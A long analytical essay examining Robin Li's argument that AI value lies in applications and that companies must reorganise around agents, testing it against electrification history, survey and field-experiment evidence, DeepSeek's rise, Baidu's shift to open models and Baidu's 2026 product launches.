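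Baidu has a commercial reason to favour this explanation, because companies that reorganise around agents will need a supplier, which could be Baidu. Yang Zirui (2026) observes in Caixin's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* that Baidu emphasises how AI changes companies because it is promoting its agents.

### What happened when factories switched to electricity

The economic historian Paul David used the same analogy in 1990, in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity.

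A steam-powered factory typically had one huge engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Machines drew their power from the shaft. Electric motors began driving factory machines in the early 1880s, but in 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

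At first, many factory owners did roughly what Li accuses companies of doing now, often just adding electric motors to their existing equipment. Under this system, called "group drive", one motor turned a section of shaft that powered several machines. The big change came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that without heavy shafts overhead, owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

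Devine (1983) also concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same capital and labour. The national figures fit this account. In American manufacturing, output relative to capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Li is therefore right that the large gains came with the redesign.

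He leaves out why factory owners waited so long. David and Wright think the main reason was that the old factories still worked, so replacing them wasn't profitable. Electricity prices began to fall substantially in real terms only around 1914 to 1917. In the 1920s, investment conditions were good, mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Owners therefore had strong reasons to build new factories and get more from each worker.

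A manager who hasn't reorganised around AI may be in the same position as a factory owner in 1905. The existing organisation works, and changing it might cost more than AI can yet return. In that case, telling managers to reorganise won't help much until AI becomes cheaper or better, or labour becomes more expensive.

The history also makes Li's warning more worrying. Nearly forty years passed between the first factory motors and the productivity surge. A power station can work for decades, but if companies need even ten years to reorganise, the owner of the hypothetical data centre in the previous section will have to replace its chips before most of the profitable customers arrive. Reorganisation might be much faster this time, though, because companies can change their approval procedures without putting up a new building.

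### Baidu's internal figures

Li presented Baidu as early evidence for his principles. He said that over the past year, the average number of agents active inside the company each day rose from 5,000 to 37,000, and the "effective tasks" they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million. Employees had also stored more than 20,000 "skills", which let people across the company use one person's know-how.

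These figures show that Baidu's employees use agents a lot. They also suggest that most of the growth came from having more agents, since each daily active agent's output rose only from about 17 tasks a week to about 27.

But the totals don't show what the tasks were worth, how much computing they required, or whether anyone would otherwise have done them. An employee who used to write a weekly report might now have an agent collect the figures, draft the text, check it and send it. Baidu could count that as one task or four, depending on how it defines a task, even though the report is the same as before.

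In May 2026, Li proposed measuring AI by the number of daily active agents rather than by token consumption. This is probably the better measure, since tokens are an expense for the customer. But a company could run 37,000 agents at a loss, so the count doesn't show whether AI has raised Baidu's revenue or profit.

Some of Baidu's other claims are more relevant to whether companies that use AI earn more. Ziniu News reports that two people with AI tools finished a job on self-driving data in one month that would have taken a traditional team of ten about three months. That is two person-months of work instead of about thirty. If the other people did other useful work, or Baidu avoided hiring them, it saved a lot of money. A Baidu vice-president also said that the company's research and development capacity per person had risen by 40%. However, Baidu chose these examples, and any large company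 could probably find a few teams for which AI has worked very well.

### Is reorganisation what's missing?

McKinsey's survey gives Li some support. Nearly three quarters of the 6% with large gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned the way they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of everyone else. But this group contained only 92 people, and the cause could run the other way. Companies that already profit from AI have more money and more reason to redesign their work. (McKinsey also sells advice on how to do it.)

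A field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups is much better evidence. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, showed some of the start-ups how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Both groups had the same access to AI tools, according to Harvard D3, so the difference was in what they knew about using the tools. The start-ups that received the information found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff than the others, which suggests that they didn't grow simply by spending more.

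The largest gains went to the top tenth of the start-ups, so a typical one should expect less. More importantly for Li's argument, a start-up has little to redesign because it is setting up its operations for the first time. The experiment shows that knowing where to use AI is valuable, but it doesn't show that an insurer with 20,000 employees and forty-year-old procedures could get similar results by reorganising.

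Evidence from older companies is less encouraging. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines American manufacturers that used AI between 2017 and 2021, before most companies had heard of generative AI. Greater use was initially associated with lower productivity, and older plants accounted for much of the loss. About half of the older plants' loss came from giving up structured management practices that had previously worked. A company that follows Li's advice to break down job boundaries might therefore lose practices it needs.

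One alternative to Li's explanation is that AI systems are still too unreliable. According to DoNews, the power-grid agent makes fault analysis 12 times as efficient, but its accuracy is only "above 70%". Suppose it takes five minutes instead of sixty and is wrong 30% of the time. If engineers can spot the wrong answers and redo that work by hand, the average fault takes 23 minutes, which makes the work about 2.6 times as fast, not 12. If they can't tell which answers are wrong, they have to check all of them.

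Unreliability surely explains some of the missing profit. Executives in the American survey named immature technology and uncertain capabilities among their main reasons for not investing in AI. But the share of respondents who saw a profit stayed about the same between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, even though models improved greatly in that time. If unreliability were the main obstacle, that share would probably have started to rise.

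High running costs are a weaker explanation. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. But high performers were about three times as likely as the others to report this limit for coding agents. Costs seem to limit the companies that gain the most from AI, because they use it the most.

The typical company spends too little on AI for the cost to cancel out a large gain. In the American survey, median expected spending at large firms was $258 per employee in 2026. If a company had revenue of $200,000 per employee, a 0.6% gain would bring in $1,200 per employee. Even if only a quarter of that were profit, the $300 would cover the AI spending.

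The remaining possibility is that companies haven't had enough time to benefit from AI. McElheran and colleagues found that manufacturers that adopted AI early and survived the initial losses later grew faster on average than other manufacturers. This pattern is called a J-curve because performance dips before it rises. Younger plants did particularly well.

This explanation is hard to separate from Li's, since reorganising itself takes time. The two lead to different predictions about companies that have used AI for several years but kept their old structure. If those companies begin to report higher profits, they needed time more than reorganisation.

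## Li's case for applications over models from 2023 to 2026

Li was telling the AI industry to concentrate on applications three years before he told companies to reorganise around them. His "applications-first" position combines at least three claims: China was building too many foundation models, a model is worthless without applications, and applications should earn more than the layers beneath them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the three are not entirely consistent.

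Li told Time that he has held this view since early 2023 and said publicly back then, "Don't focus on models; focus on applications" (Campbell, 2026, *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*). Reports from later in 2023 support him. At Baidu's cloud conference that year, Li said that models create no value directly and that start-ups had better opportunities in applications than in competing over models, according to uSMART's *百度(09888.HK)李彥宏:AI大模型的存在意義在於應用*. He also had design rules for "AI-native" applications, meaning ones built around AI from the start. For instance, they should understand ordinary language and have no more than two levels of menus.

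### Too many models

Li made his best-known complaint about models on 15 November 2023 at the X-Lake (Xili Lake) Forum in Shenzhen. The South China Morning Post reported that he called the repeated development of foundation models "a huge waste of social resources" and said China needed a million AI-native applications, not 100 big models. Fortune China's *李彦宏:不断重复开发大模型是极大浪费* (2023) has the same wording in Chinese. Li said Chinese developers had released 238 models by October, up from 79 in June.

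Li favored applications partly because he thought foundation models resembled operating systems. Smartphones needed only two, Android and iOS, and developers built a huge number of apps on them. He also expected newcomers' models to be bad. Companies and cities were hoarding advanced chips to train models from scratch, and he thought these models would be too small to have "emergent abilities", which are skills that appear only in large models trained on a lot of data. He wanted industrial policy to encourage applications instead, as Han (2023) also reported in *More AI native apps needed*.

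The figure of 238 probably exaggerates the waste. Most of the open Chinese models had between 6 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the South China Morning Post gives 175 billion for ChatGPT. For the same amount of text, the computing needed for training rises roughly in line with the number of parameters. So 238 models of 10 billion parameters each would take about as much computing as 14 models of ChatGPT's size, which may still be too many.

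Li also had an interest in discouraging competitors. Confino (2023) pointed out in *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’* that Baidu had released ERNIE 4.0 only a month earlier. Li clearly expected ERNIE to be one of the few models China would need, and he told the same forum that it was receiving more requests from software than the other 200 models combined.

A more serious objection is that nobody knew in 2023 which models would be redundant. Li partly conceded this in July 2024. According to the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2024), he said the "war of a hundred models" had wasted a great deal of computing power but had improved China's ability to catch up with the world's best.

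A calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose each developer spends 1 billion yuan and has a 5% chance of discovering how to make models much cheaper. The discovery would save everyone else 30 billion yuan in total, and a second developer who made the same discovery would save them nothing more.

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected saving, billion yuan | Cost, billion yuan | Net result, billion yuan |
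|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 4.3 | 3 | 1.3 gain |
| 8 | 34% | 10.1 | 8 | 2.1 gain |
| 20 | 64% | 19.2 | 20 | 0.8 loss |
| 100 | 99% | 29.8 | 100 | 70.2 loss |

With these invented numbers, a hundred developers are far too many, as Li said, but two or three are too few. The best number depends on how likely a discovery is and how much it would be worth, which Li couldn't have known either.

### "Worthless" without applications

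On 4 July 2024, Li told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that a foundation model without applications is worthless, whether open or closed. (Moomoo has a fuller version of the quote, in machine translation.) His example was a courier company whose customers can order a delivery with a picture or one sentence. He said this had cut the average time to order from more than three minutes to 19 seconds.

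He also warned developers not to wait for a "super app" with a billion daily users. He preferred "super capable" applications, which do a job very well for fewer people. ERNIE Bot was almost certainly already receiving 500 million requests a day, though Liu (2024), in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, reports this figure as daily users. Four months later, Li put ERNIE's daily requests at 1.5 billion, 30 times as many as a year earlier, according to Yicai Global.

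In April 2025, at Baidu's Create developer conference in Wuhan, Li extended the claim to chips. TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* quotes him as saying that even advanced models and chips are "essentially meaningless" without applications.

This is hard to dispute, but the reverse is equally true. The courier's ordering tool would be worthless without a model. If each depends on the other, a company still has to work out which one is limiting it before deciding where to spend more money.

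Two other speakers in Shanghai gave different answers, both of which called for better models. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, said that applications were not yet good enough for the available models, but that models were also not good enough for the available computing power. Zhang Peng, who runs the model developer Zhipu AI, wanted models to solve problems as people do, using sight and hearing as well as words.

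Li himself has supplied some of the best evidence for working on models. In October 2024, he said the most significant change of the previous 18 to 20 months was that models' answers had become accurate enough for users to basically trust, according to a report quoted by Slashdot. A courier can't let a model take orders if it often invents addresses, so someone building that ordering tool in early 2023 would have needed better models more than better ideas for applications.

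Fast progress in models also gives application developers a reason to wait. Li acknowledged at Create that developers were afraid new models would soon make their products obsolete. A developer might spend half its budget working around mistakes that the next version of the model no longer makes.

Falling model prices are a better argument for Li's case. At Create, Baidu priced ERNIE 4.5 Turbo at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 3.2 yuan per million output tokens, which it said was 40% of the price of DeepSeek's V3 model. Summarizing a 3,000-token contract in 500 tokens would therefore cost 0.004 yuan with ERNIE and 0.01 yuan with DeepSeek. A firm with 1,000 contracts would save 6 yuan by choosing the cheaper model, which matters far less than whether its lawyers can rely on the summaries.

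### The inverted pyramid

At Baidu World on 13 November 2025, Li said the AI industry had been a pyramid, with chips at the bottom taking most of the value and models and applications getting progressively less. He called this unhealthy and unsustainable, and said it was why the market suspected a bubble. Huanqiu's *李彦宏:AI产业结构正转变为健康的“倒金字塔”* (2025) reported his view that in a healthy industry, models would create ten times as much value as chip makers earn, and applications a hundred times as much.

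Li explained to Campbell at the same event that models were then getting perhaps a tenth as much value as chips, and applications even less. He said applications had to create much more value "in order to sustain the investment in models, in chips, and so on". If they didn't produce many successful companies, AI would be "just a bubble" and would burst sooner or later. He was thus already making this argument a year before his Shenzhen warning.

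Application revenue must eventually pay for the chips, but an industry can be healthy without reaching Li's ratios. In the first section's invented example, chips took 18 of the 100 fen that an insurer paid for an agent. The companies in between all covered their costs, although application revenue was less than six times the cost of the chips. A hundredfold ratio also becomes implausible as chip revenue grows. If chip makers earned $300 billion a year, applications would have to create $30 trillion of value, roughly the size of the American economy.

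As reported, Li compared the money chip makers earn with the value applications create, and by value he may not have meant revenue. It could include benefits nobody pays for, such as safer roads from driverless taxis. Including them would make the ratio more plausible but less relevant to investors.

The pyramid can also look worse than it is while the industry is growing. If cloud companies buy 100 billion yuan of chips in one year, 200 billion in the next and 400 billion in the third, chip makers take in 400 billion yuan in the third year. But if the chips last five years, the cloud companies need to recover only 140 billion yuan that year, a fifth of the 700 billion they have spent. Applications could bring in less than the chip makers that year and still be on course to pay for all the chips. Li's complaint becomes more serious if chip makers still take in more than applications after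 chip purchases level off.

### Will applications pay better than tokens?

Li and his managers repeated the argument on Baidu's earnings calls in 2026. In February, Li said that "application is more important than the model", according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu conference call* (2026). In May, management told investors that customers now mostly pay by the token, but that as agents begin to complete whole tasks, customers will pay for the results, in "a market far larger than tokens", according to Dolphin Research's *BIDU (Trans): Full-Stack AI Edge* (2026).

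ifeng's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) reports that by November Li had repeatedly said applications would be more profitable in the long run than selling computing power or tokens. The article contrasts this with Baidu's application revenue, which was flat that quarter. The better news so far has come from AI cloud infrastructure, which Li expects to be less profitable than applications. He said on the third-quarter call that Baidu was recovering its investment in that infrastructure faster than before, 财新网 reported.

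The forecast could still be right. Suppose an agent saves an insurer 1,000 yuan on a claim and uses 5 yuan of tokens. A supplier that charges by the token gets 5 yuan, while one that charges for the result might get 300 and leave the insurer with 700. But if ten suppliers offer equally good agents, they will undercut each other until the price is close to their costs. Most of the 1,000 yuan would then go to the insurer or its customers. To keep a large share, an application maker needs something competitors can't easily copy, such as exclusive data or a product that customers find hard to leave.

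Li's analogy with operating systems raises another difficulty. He told Campbell that only a few foundation models will survive, while many companies will succeed in applications. But when many companies depend on a few suppliers, the suppliers can often raise their prices. Apple and Google have charged commissions of up to 30% on many app sales. All apps together may well earn more than the operating systems, but a typical app developer is in a much weaker position than Apple.

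Application makers would benefit from having many good models they could easily switch between. Model developers would then have to keep their prices low. The competition that Li called wasteful in 2023 may therefore be one of the best ways to invert his pyramid.

### Testing the claims on DeepSeek

DeepSeek looked like the kind of newcomer Li had complained about. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, after his hedge fund had bought thousands of Nvidia chips. It trained its own models from scratch, and Liang said in a 2024 interview that it would concentrate on research and leave applications to other companies. It offered ordinary users a chatbot but little else.

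In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers, and let anyone download it. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors wondered whether AI would need so many expensive chips. People often cite a training cost of about $6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on, but that figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research or the purchase of chips. When Campbell asked about it, Li said that Chinese developers have to make their models efficient because they can't get the most advanced chips.

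Baidu announced in February 2025 that its search engine would offer DeepSeek's model. Its Qianfan platform also sells access to DeepSeek, and by May 2026 management was listing DeepSeek among the "high-demand" models that were increasing outside customers' token use.

DeepSeek's example weakens the claim that additional models are wasteful. The claim may be true of most of the 238 models, but DeepSeek's model unsettled the world's most valuable chip maker and gave Baidu something new to sell. If the government had restricted model development to the leading companies of 2023, it would probably have excluded DeepSeek.

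Li had also expected the gaps between models to widen. In an internal speech that Longport published in September 2024, he argued that a company that always stayed six months ahead might have 70% of the market, while its competitors had 20% or 10%. But by August 2026, Baidu's management said that different models were taking the lead in particular skills every few months, according to Dolphin Research's *BIDU (Trans): Cloud margins still have room to climb* (2026). Such short leads make a 70% share much harder to win.

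The claim that a model is worthless without applications is true, at least in a modest form. DeepSeek's models became valuable when people used them, in its own chatbot or in other companies' products. But DeepSeek didn't have to build most of those products, so "focus on applications" is doubtful advice for an unusually good research laboratory, even if it is reasonable for the industry as a whole.

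Apple's search for a partner in China is some evidence for Li's case. According to Fortune (2025), Apple reportedly passed over DeepSeek, despite its good model, because the company seemed to lack the staff and experience to support such a large customer. But the same report was bad news for Baidu, because Apple was considering Alibaba and other Baidu competitors for its Chinese AI features.

Consumer usage is evidence against Li's case. ifeng reported that in September 2026 DeepSeek's app was among the four most used AI-native apps in China, while Dazi, Baidu's standalone office agent, ranked tenth. The ranking understates Baidu's reach, because many people use its AI inside the main Baidu app. Still, a strong model can apparently attract a large audience without much work on the application around it.

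Cheap models like DeepSeek's let application makers keep more of what each customer pays, which supports Li's case. But they also make it easier for competitors to build the same application, so DeepSeek's example doesn't show whether applications will earn the most.

### From closed models to open ones

DeepSeek's success did more damage to another of Li's opinions, his preference for closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters secret and sells access to the model, while the developer of an open model publishes them so that others can run it on their own computers.

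Li argued against open models throughout 2024. In an internal speech, he said they were mostly small and untested on a large scale. He also rejected the comparison with open software such as Linux, which many programmers improve together. Yicai Global's *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says* reports that users can't tell what a model's parameters do by looking at them, and that Meta did most of the work on its open Llama model itself. In April, Li told developers in Shenzhen that open models were inefficient, according to Sun (2024). In July, he called them an "intellectual tax", a Chinese expression for something only the gullible pay for.

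Li's main commercial argument for closed models was that they cost less to run than equally capable open ones. He said a closed model was better than an open one of the same size, so an open model needed more parameters to match it. More parameters mean more computation for every token, which makes answers slower and more expensive. He accepted that open models were useful for teaching and research, but he thought businesses that had to be more efficient than their competitors should pay for closed ones.

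A model's running costs can depend much less on its total size than this argument assumed, because the model doesn't have to use all of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but processes each token with a selected set of about 37 billion. And because anyone with enough chips can run an open model, cloud companies have to compete on price.

Baidu reversed its policy within a year. In February 2025, it announced that it would open its next ERNIE models, and published the ERNIE 4.5 family on 30 June. Li told Campbell that opening a model gets a developer more attention because more people are willing to try it.

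Li still held some of his 2024 views. He maintained that such models are not truly open source because developers publish the parameters but not the training data, which prevents others from reproducing the work. He also said that openness is not "the key for value creation" and that the best model is the one that suits the application.

Giving ERNIE away fits Li's case for applications better than keeping it closed did. If the money is in applications, a company loses little by giving its model away and may gain cloud customers. In 2024, Li was saying that models are worthless by themselves while insisting that customers should pay for Baidu's. Commercial interest could explain both his earlier support for closed models and his later change. Baidu had a product to protect when ERNIE was closed, but once customers could download DeepSeek for free, it was harder to charge for a closed model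 that was no better.

### Why Baidu still builds models

Li has never suggested that Baidu should give up its own foundation model. In February 2025, two weeks after the fall in Nvidia's shares, he reportedly told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that companies still had to invest in data centres and cloud infrastructure, because building a smarter model than everyone else's takes more computing power. He was encouraging the kind of spending he would later worry about. The two positions are compatible if enough profitable applications follow, which anyone who took his advice in Dubai was betting on.

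Li justifies continuing with ERNIE by saying that Baidu's applications guide its development. He told Campbell that Baidu focused ERNIE 5.0 on skills its own products needed rather than trying to make it the best at everything. One of those skills is creative writing, which the model team trains so that ERNIE can write persuasive scripts for the digital humans that sell goods in live broadcasts.

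Management described a similar process for search in August 2026. When ERNIE gets better at understanding what users want, Baidu applies the improvement to search and sees where the results are still poor. It then uses data from search in the next round of training. In November 2026, according to 财新网, Li summed up the approach as models and agents developing in parallel and improving each other. This is more balanced than his 2023 message to start-ups that competing over models was pointless.

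The main objection is that a model trained for current products may be worse at future ones. General reasoning, for example, helps with coding, search and many tasks nobody has thought of yet. A developer that improves it might do better on all of them than one that works through a list of product requirements.

ERNIE's record since then is mixed. In May 2026, management said ERNIE 5.1 ranked first among Chinese models on the text leaderboard of LM Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Three months later, management spoke of bringing ERNIE "back to the first tier" and said it had hired leading researchers. Baidu had also split its model team into two groups, one for foundation research and one for applications. That suggests Baidu no longer trusts product needs alone to keep ERNIE competitive, though ERNIE might have fallen behind with any method in such a fast-moving market.

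### The "inevitable" bubble of 2024

Li had called AI a bubble two years before his warning in Shenzhen. At a Harvard Business Review conference in October 2024, he compared AI to the internet companies of the 1990s and described an "inevitable bubble", Asia Financial reported. He said that probably 1% of the companies would "stand out and become huge" and create a lot of value.

Some headlines reported this as a prediction that 99% would fail, which slightly overstates Li's claim, because a company can survive without becoming huge. He did expect many products to fail. TechSpot reports that he thought many of them were false innovations that would never find a lasting market. He also considered the industry quieter and healthier in 2024 than before.

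The same 1% would leave two or three of the 238 models Li counted in 2023, which fits his view that only a few will last. Of the million applications he wanted, 10,000 would be big successes and 990,000 would do less well or disappear. The advice to focus on applications may therefore be good for a country but risky for most of the people who follow it.

A month after the conference, Li said at Baidu World that the enthusiasm for large models was not a passing trend, Yicai Global reported. As in Shenzhen, he spoke of a bubble but expressed confidence in the technology.

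Li's 2024 remark differs from his Shenzhen warning in two ways. In 2024, he treated the bubble as a normal stage that the industry was already going through, and he sounded fairly relaxed about it. By 2026, he thought a bubble might still happen but that companies could prevent it by finding profitable uses for AI. The likely losers in his 2024 remark were AI companies with products nobody needed, while his concern in 2026 began with customers who had bought plenty of AI and earned little from it.

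The increase in spending probably explains some of the change, since cloud companies now have far more to lose if their customers are disappointed.

| Subject | 2023 and 2024 | By November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where value lies | In applications | In applications | None |
| Number of models | China has far too many | Only a few will last, but Baidu sells access to nearly all the major Chinese ones | Same view, different business |
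| Open or closed models | Closed models are better and cheaper for business | The best model is the one that suits the application, and Baidu has opened some of its own | Largely reversed |
| What each layer should earn | Models create no value directly | Models should create 10 times what chip makers earn, and applications 100 times | More specific |
| Baidu's own model | Keep building it | Keep building it, with applications as the guide | None in substance |
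| AI bubble | Inevitable, and about 1% of companies will become huge | Avoidable if companies that use AI earn more | From inevitable to conditional |

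## What Baidu has launched at each layer

Applications were the largest group of Baidu's launches in November 2026, in line with Li's advice. At Baidu World on 12 November, the company released new versions of four agents. It also presented a foundation model, two application-specific models, a token marketplace, a large computing system and plans for new chips, Xinhua reported. Baidu supplied nearly all the published performance figures for these products.

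### Dazi and KOOKO, the office agents

Dazi (搭子, roughly "buddy"), which Baidu launched on 22 March 2026, is a general agent for office work. It carries out tasks the user describes, using Baidu's more specialised agents if necessary. By autumn it had 9.77 million monthly users, almost 17 times as many as a quarter earlier, according to the technology journalist 李. That implies only about 590,000 users a quarter earlier, which makes the growth less surprising.

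Companies can use Dazi's enterprise edition or build their own products on its "Harness engine", the software around the model that manages its tools and steps. The hotel group 海外海 used Dazi to build an agent that sets room prices using data from the group's hotel management system and the travel site Ctrip. According to 财新网, Baidu says room revenue at the trial hotels rose by 10%. If the agent caused the rise, it helped a customer earn more, which is what Li wants to see. But a busy season could also have caused it, and 财新网 mentions no comparison with hotels that kept their old prices.

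KOOKO, which Baidu calls 库库 in China, is a document agent that researches and drafts reports, presentations, spreadsheets and code. It can work with files the user already keeps in Baidu Drive. Wang Ying, who runs the division, told Li that competitors build an agent and then try to get people to move their data to it, while Baidu put its agent where the data already was.

Baidu counts 50 million monthly KOOKO users worldwide, as 杨 reported in *百度Q3财报* (2026). Many probably came across it inside Drive. The overseas version has had 12 million users since its launch, so most of the monthly users must be in China.

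KOOKO's paying customers come from 197 countries and regions, according to Lucia (2026), in *Baidu’s Global AI Push Takes Shape in Kooko, Built Around Deliverables*. Baidu told her publication, TechNode, that annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) was growing by 50% a month. At that rate, revenue would multiply 130 times in a year, so the growth can't last long. The rate also shows little about the size of the business, since going from $10,000 to $15,000 is a 50% rise. Lucia doubts that Baidu can take its main advantage abroad, because people there often keep their work on other companies' platforms.

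### Yijing and the price of a digital human

Yijing (一镜) makes digital humans, which advertisers and merchants use as presenters. Baidu says a highly realistic one cost about 80% less to produce in the third quarter of 2026 than in the fourth quarter of 2025.

In November, Baidu added a studio for making short comic dramas, a popular kind of serial on Chinese phones. Creators can use it to turn an idea into a script, a storyboard and a finished video, then adapt the plot, characters and settings for another country. Making the video costs 0.2 yuan a second, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu’s New LLM Trading Platform Exceeds 50 Million Average Daily Calls* (2026). A 90-second episode would cost 18 yuan, or 90 yuan if the creator made five versions and kept one.

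Either price is tiny compared with the cost of hiring actors. But every other creator gets the same saving, and viewers have no more time to watch than before. Much of the benefit may go to viewers, who get more dramas to choose from, while the average creator earns no more.

### Famou and the laser cutters

Famou (伐谋) is Baidu's agent for industrial problems that have many possible solutions and a clear way to score each one, such as scheduling a production line. Baidu says its corporate customers come from 25 of China's 41 broad industrial categories, though one customer is enough for a category to count.

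财新网 gives an example from Haigao Laser (海高激光), where four robot arms cut the same piece of metal together. An engineer first has to decide which sections each arm will cut and when it will start, so that the arms don't hit each other. Famou uses production data to predict how long each step will take, then looks for a better way to divide and order the work and checks the planned movements for collisions. Baidu says designing a plan this way takes about ten minutes instead of four to eight hours.

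That is 24 to 48 times as fast, but the benefit to the factory depends on the size of its orders. If planning used to take six hours and now takes 10 minutes, and each piece takes five minutes to cut, an order for 10 pieces would go from 6 hours 50 minutes to one hour. An order for 1,000 pieces would go from a little over 89 hours to 83 and a half, a saving of less than 7%. If the engineer can plan the large order while the arms are still cutting the previous one, faster planning saves the engineer's time but doesn't finish the order any sooner.

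If the factory made 200 plans a year and an engineer cost 100 yuan an hour (also invented numbers), it would save about 117,000 yuan a year in wages. If Famou cost more than that, the factory would need some other gain to make money on it, such as winning small custom orders that it used to turn down. Haigao has so far run the whole process on one kind of piece and is still testing other kinds and batch production. The task is faster in this example, but it is too early to know whether the company earns more.

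### AI search and Apollo Go

AI search is Baidu's most widely used application, and advertisers pay for it. But a good AI answer at the top of the page gives people less reason to click on the ads below it, as ifeng points out. Making AI search more useful can therefore reduce what Baidu earns from it, at least for a while. Baidu says it is deliberately putting the user's experience ahead of short-term revenue while it changes its search engine, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

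Passengers pay for Apollo Go. By 31 October 2026, its robotaxis had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously, 34 million of them in the third quarter, and it had a presence in 30 cities. (Li gave lower totals on 12 November, 28 cities and more than 350 million kilometres. At the third quarter's rate, the difference is about three and a half months of driving, so his figures were probably from the summer.)

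Apollo Go is at different stages in the 30 cities. In Dubai, it carries paying passengers without a human driver, and it doubled its fleet there during the quarter. In London, it is still testing on public roads with Uber and Lyft, and in Hong Kong it tests driverless cars on the airport island. Orders for fully driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in a quarter. Baidu has also begun working with the car-rental company 神州租车 on holidays in which travellers use self-driving cars.

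All these figures come from Baidu, but they are better evidence of real use than a count of registered accounts, because a car has to drive every kilometre. They don't show how many of those kilometres were driven with a passenger on board. Driving empty to a pickup adds to the distance and the electricity bill without earning a fare.

### Competitors' apps have the larger AI audience

Baidu has plenty of applications, but its main one has been losing users. The Baidu App, which people use mostly for search, had 708 million monthly users in September 2025 and 604 million a year later, a fall of nearly 15%. The decline sped up during 2026, when the app lost about 11 million users between the first and second quarters, then 40 million by the end of the third.

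ByteDance's AI assistant Doubao reached 419 million monthly users in September 2026, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile that 李 and ifeng report.

| App | Monthly users, September 2026 | Uses per person per month | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu App | 604 million | not reported | Baidu |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 419 million | 72.0 | QuestMobile, in 李 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 158 million | under 20 | QuestMobile, in 李 |
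| DeepSeek | 123 million | 65.9 | QuestMobile, in 李 |
| KOOKO (Baidu) | about 50 million | not reported | Baidu |
| Dazi (Baidu) | 9.8 million | not reported | 李 |

The gap is larger when uses per person are counted. Doubao's users opened it about 30 billion times in the month, and DeepSeek's about 8 billion. Qwen has more users than DeepSeek, but they opened it fewer than 3.2 billion times. ERNIE's own app also had fewer than 20 uses per person. Baidu's 50 million KOOKO users might use it regularly, like DeepSeek's, or occasionally, like Qwen's, and how often they use it matters more than how many of them there are.

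ifeng thinks many of the Baidu App's younger users moved to Doubao, and that others now search on the social network Xiaohongshu. This is plausible, since an AI assistant answers many of the questions that people used to type into a search box. But the same person can use both apps in a month, and the two apps' user figures come from different sources, so they can't show how many people switched.

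Doubao's success supports Li's general view of applications, but it also suggests that being right about which layer matters doesn't help a company much in making a product people prefer. Baidu launched ERNIE Bot, the first Chinese product built to match ChatGPT, on 16 March 2023, and Li has recommended applications since that year. Yet ByteDance's Doubao has about 43 times as many users as Dazi.

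### ERNIE 5.5 Flash

ERNIE has gone through several generations since that first chatbot, reaching version 5.0 in November 2025. Baidu describes 5.0 as "omni-modal", meaning that one model handles text, images and other media. Despite these releases, 任 (2026) wrote in *转向B端、启用孙天祥，百度AI还剩几张底牌？* that by the middle of 2026, people comparing Chinese models rarely mentioned ERNIE.

The next version was ERNIE 5.5 Flash. On 6 November 2026, Baidu published the base model, which had learned to continue text from 33.5 trillion tokens but needed further training to follow instructions reliably. Flash Preview, released on 11 November, is the first version with that further training, as TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) explains. Baidu first sold access to Flash Preview through Qianfan, then published its parameters too on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu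 opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

Flash has 280 billion parameters but uses only 14 billion, or 5%, for each token. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) describes Flash's "mixture of experts" design. Engineers divide much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Flash needs well under half the calculation per token of DeepSeek's older V3.

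The design reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need any of the experts. In the more compact of the two published formats, each parameter takes up one byte, so the parameters alone fill about 280 gigabytes of the chips' memory. That suits a cloud company serving thousands of customers from the same copy much better than a small firm with one server.

Flash can also take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for a large collection of documents or a whole software project. This helps agents, which often have to keep the results of many earlier steps. Xinhua describes Flash's scores on tests of computer and automation tasks as "competitive", a weaker claim than saying they are the highest.

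### Two models built for particular applications

Baidu launched two more specialised models on 12 November. It first built the ERNIE Lightning deep thinking model for its own search engine. The model has to understand complicated questions and use tools while answering huge numbers of people quickly. The other, Ernie-Wizshot-Me, generates video with detailed facial expressions and movements for products such as Yijing. Baidu sells both to other companies through Qianfan.

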